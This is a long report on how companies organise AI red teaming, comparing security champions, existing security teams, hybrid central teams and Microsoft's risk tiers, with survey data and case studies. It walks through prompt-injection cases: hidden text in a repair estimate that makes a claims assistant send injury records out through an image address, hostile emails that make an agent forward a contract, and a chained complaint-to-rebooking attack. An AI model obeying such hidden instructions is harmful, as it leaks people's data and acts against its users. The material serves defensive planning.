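Software security has much more data, because many companies already have security champions in their development teams. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is a regular interview-based survey of software-security programmes. Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) covers 130 organisations with about 270,000 developers, 7,500 champions and 3,600 members of central software-security groups. That is one champion for every 36 developers and one central specialist for every 75.

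The average covers all 130 organisations, but 50 of them had no champions. The other 80 had a mean of 93 champions each but a median of 40, so a few very large programmes raise the mean.

BSIMM scores an organisation by how many of 126 security activities assessors observe there. The top-scoring fifth averaged about 73 activities and the bottom fifth about 22. Champion programmes existed at 88% of firms in the highest-scoring group and 38% in the lowest, although another passage in the report gives 20% for the lowest. The correlation is strong with either figure. Synopsys, which published the survey at the time, wrote that deciding to run a champion programme has a "measurable impact".

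The report cautions, however, that "we don't have enough data to say which is the cause". Older security programmes score higher and are also more likely to have champions. Of the 49 firms that BSIMM had assessed more than once, 78% had champions, compared with 52% of those on their first assessment. A company that has worked on security for ten years has had time to recruit champions and adopt dozens of other practices. Generous funding or a determined security chief could also lead to both champions and a high score. The score counts activities, so a high score doesn't show that the software has fewer faults.

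*Security Champions Without Support* (Gutfleisch, Schöps and colleagues, 2023) is a smaller study of five development teams at a large e-commerce company that had appointed champions. The researchers measured which security practices each team adopted and held 15 interviews with champions and developers. Adoption varied widely between the teams. The champions differed in knowledge and commitment, but they agreed that the company's security experts and management gave them too little support. Five teams at one company are too few to establish whether champions work in general, but the study shows that appointing them isn't enough.

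How a company recruits champions may also matter. *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects* (Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 73 champions and interviews with 11 people at Visma, a large Norwegian software company. Champions who volunteered had different motives from those assigned by managers, and the two groups described their tasks differently. The researchers also found problems with onboarding, communication and training.

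Applying any of this directly to AI is risky. A security champion typically reviews code and answers colleagues' questions, while an AI red teamer has to provoke failures in a system that may behave differently each time. In BSIMM15, the edition after the 2023 report, Black Duck found that most of the 121 participating organisations had not yet defined the new openings that AI gives attackers. The next edition (Black Duck, 2026) reported a 10% rise in teams using intelligence about attacks to track new AI vulnerabilities. That is useful preparation, but we can infer little from it about how well champions can attack an AI agent.

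### What embedding costs

Embedded testers may be isolated from other specialists. A tester on the email agent could spend a week rediscovering an attack that someone on the calendar team had already found. A lone tester also has nobody to take over when the material becomes distressing. Regular meetings help with the isolation. In OWASP's *Security Champions Guide*, one organiser describes meetings that begin with the champions' current problems and sometimes spend the whole session on them. Black Duck also found 29% more organisations offering security expertise through open collaboration channels, where developers can ask questions without waiting for a meeting. For distressing material, *PersonaTeaming* suggests that testers may feel more distance when they write attacks as a third-person character rather than as themselves. That might make the work easier, but a lone tester would still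 need a colleague who could take over.

Testers in different teams may also apply different standards. One might treat a leaked email address as an emergency while another files it as a minor bug, and a manager comparing their reports would draw the wrong conclusion about which product is safer. Each tester may also build a separate tool for sending hostile emails and scoring the results. A common severity scale, a catalogue like Google's and a shared toolkit such as Microsoft's PyRIT would prevent much of this inconsistency and duplication. But someone has to maintain them, and an organisation that funds that work has already started to build a small central team.

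Insiders can also be too used to the product to notice some of its faults. Salesforce argues that a wider group of testers can find risks that the builders missed. It holds hackathons in which employees attack a model together. An embedded tester could organise a hackathon for the email agent and invite people from sales, whose emails are very different from those engineers receive.

The hardest drawback to avoid is lost testing time. Red teaming competes with other work in the release cycle, as *PersonaTeaming* points out, and an engineer who does both jobs feels this most directly. When the email agent falls behind schedule, the team notices the unfinished feature but not the attack the engineer didn't try. A champion is no better placed to insist on time for testing because, as Hocke and Cano note in *Security Champions*, champions have no formal authority over their teammates or the team's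 priorities.

Automated attacks that run after every change can keep some testing going during a busy week, but someone still has to read the results and invent new attacks. A specialist placed in the team with no features to deliver has more time for this. Few organisations can afford one for every product, and Black Duck says that dedicating security staff to each project is usually not feasible. An agent that can send email in a user's name may well justify a full-time specialist, but a champion who knows whom to contact could probably cover a tool that only suggests subject lines.

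## The case for using existing security, safety and testing teams

A company that can't pay for AI specialists usually still employs people whose job is to find faults. Its security testers break into its software, its trust and safety staff study abuse, and its quality engineers check each release. Like a dedicated red team, these departments are often separate from the product groups.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a September 2025 position paper by Anusha Sinha and colleagues, gives a better reason than convenience for assigning the work to existing teams. It argues that AI red teaming belongs inside cyber red teaming because real attackers don't treat the two as separate.

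### Attackers take the easiest way in

An attacker who wants the customer records behind a chatbot could spend a week prompting the model to reveal them, or could find an unpatched server and copy the database. Sinha and colleagues regard imitating a real adversary as the defining feature of red teaming, so they want one exercise to test both routes.

They add that parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination, and that a secure system can contain insecure parts if the right controls surround them. Security departments are well suited to providing such controls because they routinely limit what programs can access.

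Ram Shankar Siva Kumar's experience offers some support for using existing teams. He wrote in SC Media that "Traditional security exploits still rule," and his view carries some weight because he founded a specialist team, Microsoft's AI Red Team.

Cyber red teams also have working habits that many AI testers lack. They start with a threat model, as Microsoft's AI testers do. Sinha and colleagues criticise some jailbreak researchers for skipping this step and never considering whether the attacker could have found the same material with a web search. Cyber red teams also agree rules of engagement before testing, and they have better tools. Metasploit, for example, combines many attack techniques in one program, whereas most open-source tools for attacking AI are research code that nobody maintains regularly. Microsoft's PyRIT is at least a partial exception.

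Security teams also know how to handle a flaw in someone else's product, which matters to any company that buys its model from a supplier. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the affected organisations privately and gives them time to fix the flaw before publishing it. Researchers reported a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI patched it. Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

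There is also a case for involving quality engineers. In *AI Red Teaming: Applying Software TEVV for AI Evaluations*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) treats AI red teaming as part of the testing and evaluation that software engineers have done for more than four decades, and warns against "reinventing the wheel". *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reports that some experts consider attacking a model through prompts closer to stress testing than to cyber red teaming. If they are right, part of the job belongs with quality engineers, who already run thousands of test cases.

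These arguments don't justify simply adding AI to a busy security tester's duties. Sinha and colleagues want cyber red teams with extra AI expertise, though they would also accept AI red teams with extra security expertise. They argue for combining the skills, which a dedicated team could do just as well, so the choice between a dedicated team and an existing one still depends on how much time and skill the existing staff have.

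### Two literatures that rarely meet

The paper's main evidence is a comparison of 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming, taken from an earlier review by Sinha and several of the same colleagues. They recorded which stages of an exercise each paper described. The cyber papers covered more of the stages, but none described a red team exploiting an AI component. Every AI paper did describe that. None of them, however, reported any of these stages:

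- agreeing the goals and rules before the exercise
- scanning the system
- analysing it for vulnerabilities
- exploiting a conventional software flaw

This count of papers doesn't measure how well either kind of team performs. A researcher writing about a new jailbreak has little reason to mention a server scan, even if the same team scans servers every week. Microsoft's AI Red Team found the outdated FFmpeg in its video application by scanning, so at least one AI team does work that is missing from the 99 papers. The perfect score for exploiting AI is unsurprising, since that is the subject of papers on AI red teaming.

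The comparison does show that the two groups seldom write about each other's work. A security tester would find no examples of attacking a chatbot in those 69 papers.

### The case against retrofitting

Some people in the industry think existing teams are the wrong place to start. In a 2025 article for the Cloud Security Alliance, *AI Red Teaming: Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*, Julie Peterson calls retrofitting IT or security teams for AI risks "inadequate and potentially dangerous" and says organisations need dedicated AI security teams. Peterson is a marketing lead at TrojAI, which sells AI security and so stands to benefit from that conclusion. However, the article draws on a panel of practitioners, and Sinha and colleagues cite TrojAI's posting of it when they set out the opposing view that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing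 quickly.

The best evidence for that view comes from Microsoft. Its AI Red Team specialised in attacking machine learning before GPT-4 arrived, yet its existing attacks didn't work on large language models. In CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), Siva Kumar said that the team's tool "broke" and that the team had to "retool completely". If specialists had to start again, a tester experienced in networks and web applications has even more to learn. The episode also shows that a specialist's advantage can disappear quickly.

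The tester also has to get used to repeating attacks. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that organises security testing, told CSO Online that an attack on an AI system might succeed once in 100 tries or 90 times in 100. If an attack succeeds once in 100 tries on average, a tester has a 63% chance of seeing it succeed in 100 independent tries and needs about 300 for a 95% chance. A tester who is used to moving on after an exploit fails once will pass unsafe systems.

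Many AI faults also have no patch. Researchers have known for over a decade that small changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it, but they have made little progress on a fix. Sinha and colleagues reply that security teams have dealt with unpatchable flaws before. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, so engineers block the known attacks, make new ones harder and add other defences around the weak part. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording an unpatchable AI fault as a class of weakness and listing each successful attack under it. This is a good answer for an experienced security department, but it will work less well in one that judges its testers by how many tickets they close, because the ticket for an unpatchable fault stays open.

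The hardest objection to answer is that some harms fall outside security. Cyber red teams mainly look for damage to the organisation, such as lost money or reputation, rather than harm to users. Peterson points out that many good AI red teamers come from unusual backgrounds, including art and writing, because the work depends so much on language. Siva Kumar's team now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. Sinha and colleagues concede much of this, and advise cyber red teams to consult psychologists, chemists or virologists when an exercise covers risks in those fields.

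A dedicated team will also lack some of the expertise it needs. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* acknowledges that many of the highest-risk failures call for subject, language or regional knowledge that "no single internal team can fully replicate". Every arrangement therefore needs outside help with some harms, although a security department will need it sooner.

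Sinha and colleagues have the stronger argument about hostile attacks on whole systems, and some of the evidence for it comes from Peterson's article. People with academic backgrounds often build AI systems without basic protections, according to the article, and some services don't require a password. Peterson's side is stronger on accidental harm. Microsoft still keeps its cyber and AI red teams in separate organisations, but they increasingly work together. Pete Bryan, technical lead of the AI team, told CSO Online that agents are bringing the two kinds of red team together and that the "AI" in the name may eventually become redundant.

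### A poisoned repair estimate

Suppose an insurer gives its claims handlers an AI assistant that reads uploaded documents, searches past claims and writes summaries. To save time, its developers let it search every claim in the company, although each handler may open only some of them. Security engineers call this a confused deputy: a program with more access than its user, which an attacker can trick into misusing it. The attack takes four steps:

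1. A claimant uploads a repair estimate for a damaged car. White text on the last page tells the assistant to find other injury claims from the same town and add a picture to its summary, with the details of those claims written into the picture's web address.
2. A handler asks for a summary of the estimate.
3. The assistant reads the hidden text as an instruction and searches the claims.
4. The handler's screen tries to load the picture, which sends the address, and the records in it, to the claimant's server. The handler sees a normal summary with a broken image.

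The insurer has no AI red team, so three departments each test the assistant in their usual way. The split below is a judgement about what such departments normally look for, and a good tester in any of them might do better.

| Department | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The assistant can open every claim, and its summaries can load pictures from any address | The hidden instruction, if it fails on the first few tries |
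| Trust and safety | Abusive or biased replies, and the danger to a claimant whose former partner learns their new address | An instruction that arrives in a file, because the team tests what people type |
| Quality | Summaries that are wrong or get worse after an update | Any attack at all, if every document in the test set is honest |

Security has the best chance of preventing the leak, because fixing either of its two findings would stop it. But it might rate both as minor, since the assistant is an internal tool and its wide access looks harmless until someone shows that an outsider can steer it. Departments also tend to test for what they already fear. SecurityBrief UK reports that in a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Google, 52% of respondents named data exposure as their top AI security concern and only 12% named damage to a model's integrity. A department with those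 priorities would guard the claims database carefully but might never think to attack it with a repair estimate. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* makes a similar point about tools, which allow a red team to test some things but not others and can leave an organisation with a false sense of security.

Unless the insurer has assigned responsibility for this gap, no one has it, because the attack arrives in content, works through the model's behaviour and sends data out as network traffic. The head of security is the natural choice, because the result is a data breach and the lasting fixes are to access and network settings. The assistant should be able to search only the claims that the handler is allowed to open, and the handler's screen should not load images from outside addresses.

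The trust and safety team can assess how much harm a leaked injury record would cause, which determines how urgent the fix is. The quality team can keep the poisoned estimate, reword it and run it 300 times before each release. Its systems already handle this kind of tedious work well.

### Who does this work in ordinary companies

Surveys suggest that existing staff handle AI security in most companies, but they provide less evidence about who does the red teaming. Security vendors, which benefit when readers worry, paid for most of these surveys.

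SandboxAQ, which has a cybersecurity business, surveyed more than 100 senior security leaders in the United States and the EU. It found that 10% of companies had a dedicated AI security team and that IT or security staff were responsible for the work in most organisations, according to BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025). But in an undated Microsoft guide to securing AI, 45% of respondents said they had a dedicated team. Microsoft describes these teams as cross-functional, so some may consist of people who also have other jobs.

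Pentera, which sells security testing, commissioned a December 2025 survey of 300 US enterprises with at least 3,000 employees for its *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026). Several teams shared responsibility for AI security at 56% of the enterprises, the security team was solely responsible at 20%, and IT or infrastructure was responsible at 16%. Only 1% had a separate budget for AI security, while 78% paid for it from broader security budgets.

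Estimates of how many companies test their AI vary widely. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) presents a survey by IANS, a security research and advisory firm, and the recruiter Artico Search. HackerOne (2026) published a survey in March, and THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) covers one by the data-security company Kiteworks.

| Survey | Sample | Result |
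|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico Search | 113 chief information security officers | 16% use AI-specific red teaming and adversarial testing; about 71% have never tested their AI this way |
| Pentera | 300 large US enterprises | 52% include AI systems in penetration tests |
| HackerOne | More than 300 security leaders in six countries, at organisations with revenue of at least $250 million | 66% formally test at least 61% of their AI systems |
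| Kiteworks | 225 security, IT and risk leaders in 10 industries | 6% of education organisations have done AI red teaming |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in who was surveyed and what they were asked. HackerOne accepted only people who help to track, manage or test their organisation's AI, so it was more likely to reach companies that do some testing. "Formal testing" can also include automated scans that aren't red teaming. The Kiteworks figure of 6% for education may represent only one or two people, since about 22 respondents would have worked in education if its 10 industries were equally represented.

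Other figures are easy to misread as measures of how many teams attack AI systems. Only 4% of Pentera's respondents had added no AI scenarios to their red teaming, but the most common scenario was phishing written with AI, which is an attack on employees. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found in a 2026 survey that 61% of practitioners use AI in red-team work, but this doesn't measure how many of them attack AI systems.

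HackerOne came closest to asking who attacks the AI. Luke Stephens, a security consultant writing for the company in *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don’t*, reports that responsibility is often shared among security staff, AI engineers and outside providers, but gives no percentages. The IANS result is the most useful for an ordinary company, because IANS asked about AI-specific testing and its sponsors have less to gain from the answer. It suggests that many organisations using the existing-team model have made someone responsible for AI security but do not yet have anyone attacking the AI.

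### Time, training and a named owner

Security leaders in Pentera's survey were more likely to see expertise than money as a main barrier to securing AI. Asked for their two biggest barriers, 50% chose a lack of expertise, 30% said that testing methods were still unclear, and 17% chose budget.

Training can close part of that gap. SANS now offers a course on penetration testing for AI systems, and Microsoft's training module *What is AI red teaming?* explains how the work differs from traditional red teaming. The training should differ by department. Security testers need practice with attacks that work only occasionally, while quality engineers need to learn to write hostile documents. Trust and safety staff need to know how files and tools feed text to a model. Lawyers and risk managers can help too. Majumdar and colleagues regard red teaming as a way of thinking that people without technical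 training can use.

Even trained testers need protected time, because live incidents in a security department usually take priority over an untested assistant. Two testers with one protected day a week each would give the insurer roughly 90 days of testing a year, enough for several careful operations. The testers will keep those days only if the head of security also agrees what other work they will stop doing. Automated attacks on every deployment would let them test more in the same hours, but Adrian Sanabria of IANS, who recommends them, warns that they take a lot of custom work to set up.

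The company also has to make one person responsible for the whole job. CIO Influence reports that 76% of organisations in a survey by HiddenLayer, an AI security company, were still debating which teams should control AI security. Stephens points out that naming an owner isn't enough by itself, because most organisations in HackerOne's survey had formal owners and attacks were still common. The owner needs specific duties, such as keeping the list of AI systems, deciding who tests each one, assigning findings that don't clearly belong to one department and making sure someone repeats the attack after the repair.

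Outside specialists can cover what the departments don't know, but the company should hire them for defined risks. According to Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*, AI red teaming costs from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for a full-system assessment. The enterprises in Pentera's survey spent an average of about $300,000 a year on penetration testing. Those with fewer than 5,000 employees spent about $223,000, so a $200,000 assessment would use up most of their budget.

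The insurer can get more useful knowledge from a narrower contract. It doesn't need a virologist, but it might pay a psychologist for a few days to write test conversations in which the user has just been in a serious accident, and hire native speakers to try the poisoned estimate in the languages its customers use. The security team can then run those tests whenever the assistant changes.

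## The case for a hybrid: a central team for high risk, product teams for the rest

If an organisation has more AI systems than its few AI specialists can test, the specialists can test the ones where a failure would do the most harm, and product teams can test the rest. Suppose the airline has two specialists for its three systems. The chatbot can open bookings and the rebooking tool can cancel tickets, so the specialists attack those. The third system summarises complaints for staff, who can still read the original letter, so its developers test it with someone from the complaints desk.

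The argument for this hybrid is that it uses scarce specialists where they do the most good. If a central team tests everything, products have to queue, and some will launch before they are tested. Putting a specialist in every product team is expensive, and it gives the complaints summariser as much expert attention as the riskier rebooking tool. Under a hybrid, somebody tests every system, and the people who know a product do the testing that depends on knowing it. For example, a complaints handler will notice that a summary has left out the passenger's medical condition, which a jailbreak specialist may miss.

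Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives the clearest published rule for dividing the work. The company filed it with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that collects such reports from AI developers. An independent AI Red Team tests the models and products that Microsoft has designated high risk. Product teams generally do the manual red teaming of the rest, and Microsoft reviews their results as part of its launch-readiness assessment.

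### How a system gets its route

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), employees answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and software uses the answers to select the requirements the release must meet. Asking for facts is sensible because developers can more reliably say whether a tool can send email than whether it is dangerous.

A separate programme reviews what Microsoft calls Sensitive Uses, which are systems whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft completed more than 450 of these reviews between July 2025 and June 2026. That is over four times the number of operations its AI Red Team completed in 2025, so most of the systems probably did not get their own red-team operation.

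Phi-4, a family of small language models released from December 2024, went to the specialists. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the break-fix cycle that Microsoft had also used for Phi-3. The developers repeated it until they and Microsoft's responsible AI experts considered the models safe enough to release:

1. The developers and the AI Red Team listed the risks. The testers concentrated on new abilities that existing automated tests didn't cover, which for Phi-4 meant understanding speech in eight languages.
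2. The developers trained the models on safety data and ran their own evaluations to choose candidates for release.
3. The testers attacked the candidates. Persuasion and misleading context worked best, and persuasion was most effective in French and Italian.
4. The developers used the findings to decide what safety data to add and what else to fix.

Red teaming also showed that the speech model would guess personal characteristics, such as personality or country of origin, from a speaker's voice. It did so in 27% of test prompts. A standing instruction not to guess cut the rate to 0.4%, but a developer who downloads the model can leave that instruction out.

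The most detailed account of testing by product teams covers MAI-Image-1, a Microsoft image generator from autumn 2025. Microsoft says the teams that developed the model also tested it but doesn't give its risk tier, so the case shows how developers test their own model but not necessarily how the rule for dividing work by risk operates. The teams first attacked the model with its safety filters off to see what it would produce without them. They then switched the filters on, tried hostile prompts, added detectors for the harmful images that still got through, and ran a public benchmark.

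Last, they looked at child safety and found that an innocent request, such as "people jumping on a trampoline", could produce pictures of children nobody had asked for. The developers made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless images. Separate assessment teams reviewed the results at each release checkpoint. After launch, the developers built a testing platform for the product and used it on the next version.

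### Products that take a mixed route

Some products fall between the two routes. Copilot Cowork is an agent that can send email and manage calendars in Microsoft 365, and its ability to act for users triggered a Sensitive Use review. The AI Red Team helped the reviewers identify the main risks, including hidden instructions and harmful content. Cowork's developers then ran the evaluations. They also made the agent ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original request already gave permission. This approach takes much less of the red team's time than a full operation, because the team helps decide what to test but leaves the testing to the developers.

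Copilot Health suggests that the central team doesn't always lead the testing of high-stakes products. The product answers medical questions using people's health records and wearable data. It had a Sensitive Use review, but Microsoft credits the red teaming to the product team. Members of the public and more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries also evaluated it. One risk was that users would leave out important information. Someone who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which a clinician is more likely than a security tester to ask about.

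### Four operations for every hundred reviews

Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, 50% more than in 2024. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. These figures give a ratio of about four operations for every 100 reviews.

This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude because the two periods overlap by just six months. Figures for 2024 alone give a similar result, though. Microsoft counted 67 operations and more than 1,300 generative AI cases that year, or about five operations per 100 cases.

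A bigger problem is that neither an operation nor a review corresponds to one product. Bullwinkel and colleagues' figures for 2021 to 2024 work out to about 1.25 products per operation. At that rate, 100 operations in 2025 would have covered 125 products. A product can also be reviewed more than once, such as when its developers switch to a newer model or add a language. If the average product had three reviews, the 2,500 reviews would represent about 830 products, and the AI Red Team would have tested 15% of them. Some operations are research and don't lead to a launch, which would lower that share.

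Even 15% would leave most products to their own teams. Reviews also rose by about 90% between 2024 and the year to June 2026, faster than operations rose from 2024 to 2025, so product teams have probably taken on most of the extra work. The figures don't show how well they did it, because a product can reach a launch review whether its team attacked it for a month or an afternoon.

### Tools that carry the specialists' knowledge

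If product teams are to test most systems, they need more than a policy from the specialists. Microsoft's AI Red Team and its product teams both use PyRIT to automate attacks, but the tool mainly helps security researchers look for faults in a finished system.

In May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART (Risk Assessment & Measurement Platform for Agentic Red Teaming) for engineers who are still building an agent. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) explains that techniques effective against one agent often work on another with small changes, but the lessons tend to stay in the report on a single exercise. RAMPART uses PyRIT's attacks and lets engineers turn a finding into a test they can keep running.

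Suppose a specialist discovers that the email agent will forward a contract when an incoming message contains hidden instructions. An engineer on the product team would turn that into a test as follows:

1. The engineer writes a short program, called an adapter, that lets RAMPART operate the agent.
2. The test gives the agent an inbox with the hostile message in it and asks for an ordinary summary.
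3. RAMPART checks what the agent did, including which tools it used and whether it sent anything. A polite refusal in the summary doesn't count as a pass if the contract has already gone.
4. The test runs again whenever someone changes the agent's code, and the team treats a failure like any other bug.

The engineer can run the test many times and set a pass mark. In Microsoft's example, an action must be safe in at least 80% of runs. That mark would be far too low for the contract. If each hostile email has a 20% chance of success, an attacker who sends five has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. The number of runs also matters. An agent that is safe only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of reaching the 80% mark in ten runs, but only about a 2% chance in 100.

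Microsoft used the tool on its own products before releasing it, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*. In CyberScoop's *Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft’s new red team combo AI agents*, Siva Kumar of the AI Red Team said it had cut a week of manual work on a reported vulnerability to hours. That work included reproducing the fault, finding variants of it, and testing the repair against them. The estimate comes from a manager whose team built the tool, but the saving is plausible because so much of the work is repetitive.

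RAMPART is less help with faults nobody has thought of. It is most developed for testing hidden instructions in documents, emails and similar material, and the engineer still has to decide what the agent should never do. Clarity, which Microsoft released at the same time, is meant to help with that decision. It takes a team through questions about its design before anyone writes code, and uses several AI reviewers to suggest how the design could fail.

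The centre also trains people. More than 3,000 engineers attended Microsoft's workshops on identifying how someone might attack an agent. Responsible AI champions in the product groups help teams use the central tools and prepare their documents for review.

### How other companies describe their testing

The OECD asks every company in its reporting series the same question about testing, so their answers can be compared. OECD analysts found that many of the first 20 organisations to report used red teaming or similar methods. Brookings, a US research institute, warns that the framework's flexibility still makes the reports hard to compare, and some companies answer in much more detail than others.

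The table below draws on the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Reports* from Google (2025), Salesforce (2025) and OpenAI (2025). It also includes Anthropic and the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. Anthropic answers the question by referring readers to its website, where its *Voluntary Commitments* gives a short description.

| Company | Who tests | How they divide the work |
|---|---|---|
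| Microsoft | Product teams and a central AI Red Team | By risk |
| Google | An AI Red Team for security and a Content Adversarial Red Team, plus tests of each application before launch | Mainly by type of fault |
| Salesforce | Responsible AI & Technology staff for bias and toxic content, product-security staff for attacks | By type of fault |
| NTT | Outside red teams for language models that the public uses, internal teams for document-search systems inside organisations | By who uses the system |
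| OpenAI | Human experts and automated tools, with more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o | Not stated for internal testers |
| Anthropic | Internal and external red teams | Not stated |

Only Microsoft gives a rule based on risk. NTT's rule comes closest, since a fault in a public model can reach more people, but its internal teams carry out "functional and operational checks", which may not include any attacks. Other companies may divide their testing by risk without mentioning it. The companies' descriptions of themselves, mostly from spring 2025, contain almost nothing about how often product teams find serious faults.

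### Rotation and lending

A company can also combine central and product testing by rotating people between them. A tester might spend a year in the central team and then six months with a product group. The airline's specialist would take the latest attacks to the rebooking team and come back knowing how ticket rules work and which of that team's tests are weak. Rotation also lets a lone product tester return to colleagues who do the same job.

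Rotation's main difficulty is continuity. If one of the airline's two specialists is always away, the central team has only half its staff, and each move interrupts work that someone else must pick up. A returning tester also shouldn't lead the next operation on the product they have just helped to build. None of the six companies in the table describes rotation in its answer about testing, so the case for it is based only on reasoning.

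In a central pool, specialists keep their central manager and salary but join a product team for one project. The airline could lend someone to the rebooking team from the first design meeting until launch, then send the same person to the next high-risk product. The product team would get early input from a tester, as it would with an embedded one, without needing a permanent post. But two products may need the same person at the same time, and once the loan ends, the product team may have nobody who can test the next change. A saved set of RAMPART tests would cover part of that gap.

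Salesforce has something close to a pool of staff it lends to product teams. Product managers from its Responsible AI & Technology team work with each product team during a review to identify risks, and a separate testing team helps when a fix needs more checking. By September 2024 the company had run 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises. It reports that testing before launch reduced toxic, biased or unsafe output by 35% in one marketing feature. The staff it lends are mostly reviewers, though, and a pool of red teamers would need to spend more time attacking the products.

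### Where the division can fail

A hybrid depends on putting each system in the right tier, and a system can become too risky for its original tier. Suppose the airline's developers let the complaints summariser issue travel vouchers. The tool can now give away money, and a passenger could hide instructions in a complaint, but the company's records still list it as a summarising tool. Records can go out of date without anyone being dishonest, but a team in a hurry also has a reason to choose the answers that lead to fewer requirements.

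The best protection is to ask the questions again whenever a system gains a new tool, data source or group of users. Microsoft has added quality control to its sorting process, and a smaller organisation could have its central team check a random sample. If six of 60 lower-tier systems belong in the higher tier, a check of ten has a 68% chance of including at least one. Checking a few answers is much quicker than running an operation, so the team could probably check more than ten.

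Faults that involve two systems are harder to catch. The airline's rebooking tool might read the complaint summaries to find passengers who need a new flight. A passenger writes a complaint containing a hidden instruction to cancel someone else's ticket, the summariser copies it into the summary, and the rebooking tool cancels the ticket. Both teams can report a pass despite this fault, because the product team has checked only that the summaries are accurate and the specialists have attacked the rebooking tool only through its own chat window.

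Microsoft had a fault at a boundary like this. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without the access appearing in the main audit log, where customers' administrators would look. Another logging system had recorded the activity, and after searching more than 90 million log entries, Microsoft found no evidence of harm to customers. A tester who tested only Copilot's replies would have had no reason to check the log.

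Dividing the work by organisation can create similar gaps. According to CSO Online, agents combine conventional software risks with AI-specific ones in ways that neither Microsoft's cyber red team nor its AI Red Team can address alone. Microsoft also found in 2024 that attackers often exploited differences between the safety systems of different AI products. This is a serious problem for any hybrid, which deliberately tests some products less thoroughly than others.

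One answer is to set the tier by what a system can reach, including through other systems. The complaints summariser would then move up a tier as soon as the rebooking tool started reading its output, and the specialists would test the two together. When Microsoft confirms a fault in one AI service, it opens cases for other services that use similar models. Google likewise checks whether a known risk in one application has appeared in others. Both practices stop a fault from spreading only after someone has found it.

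Product teams also have to judge their own work. After the Cowork evaluations, Microsoft reported "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks, without giving a figure or a point of comparison. A launch reviewer would need both, and would also need to know which attacks the team tried, because a product can pass every test its builders thought of and still be vulnerable to others. Even a precise score can mislead. Researchers at Microsoft found serious weaknesses in common red-teaming measures and in the use of one AI model to judge another.

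Microsoft's reply is that experts outside the product team review its results, so the team doesn't make the final decision. This works better if the central team also writes the minimum set of attacks and sets the pass marks, so that an engineer with a deadline can't settle for 80%. The reviewers can then rerun a few of the tests and add one attack that the product team hasn't seen. If the new attack succeeds easily, they have good reason to send the product to the central team, whatever tier it started in.

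## Whether closeness to the builders weakens the testing

Critics of embedding say that testers who work with the builders every day start to think like them and try fewer kinds of attack. They also say these testers play down some faults or leave them out because they have to get along with their colleagues. Defenders answer that outsiders miss faults that only someone who knows the product would look for, and that builders act faster on a warning from a colleague they trust.

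All of these claims could be true at once, because finding a fault, reporting it and getting it fixed are separate outcomes. Suppose the airline's rebooking tool has ten serious faults. An embedded tester finds eight, reports six and gets five fixed. A separate team finds six, reports all six and gets three fixed. Passengers are safer with the embedded tester because more faults get fixed. But the embedded tester has kept quiet about two known faults, so whoever runs the launch review will think the tool is safer than it is.

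These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have published real ones. The available evidence usually covers only one of the three outcomes, and much of it comes from outside AI.

### Seventeen interviews in China

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), the closest study of working AI red teams, is based on interviews with 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did. The researchers found the first participants through social networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them to suggest others. The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year.

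| Role | Participants | Size of red team |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red teamer at a technology company | 5 | 8, 8, 10, 15 and 50 |
| Internal engineer who also red-teams | 3 | 4, 10 and 20–30 |
| Product manager with red-teaming duties | 1 | Not given |
| Outsourced red teamer | 2 | 6; the other's varies by project |
| University researcher | 5 | 7–8, 8 and 10; two not given |
| Outside expert on a government project | 1 | 10 |

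Testing mostly came late. Eleven participants said it began after developers had built the software, and four said it came just before public release. By then, people have a reason to resist a serious finding because acting on it would mean reworking the software.

The red teams were often small and junior. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One participant said that being outnumbered put the red team under social pressure throughout an exercise.

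Ren and colleagues group the obstacles under resistance, inertia and mediocrity (which they call "mediocracy"). Resistance occurs when an organisation learns of a serious fault and refuses to make the necessary change. In one case, a red team broke into a weather-prediction system through a backdoor, paused the sensors linked to the AI and generated false disaster reports. The organisation's leaders first thought the reports might make good social media promotion, but later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The fault lay in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not repair it.

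A red team suffers from inertia when the way it works leads it to find few problems in an unsafe system. For example, a manager told one team to use its imagination, reasoning that engineers would already have fixed any attack described online. If the manager was wrong, the team would have missed some of the easiest attacks available to an outsider.

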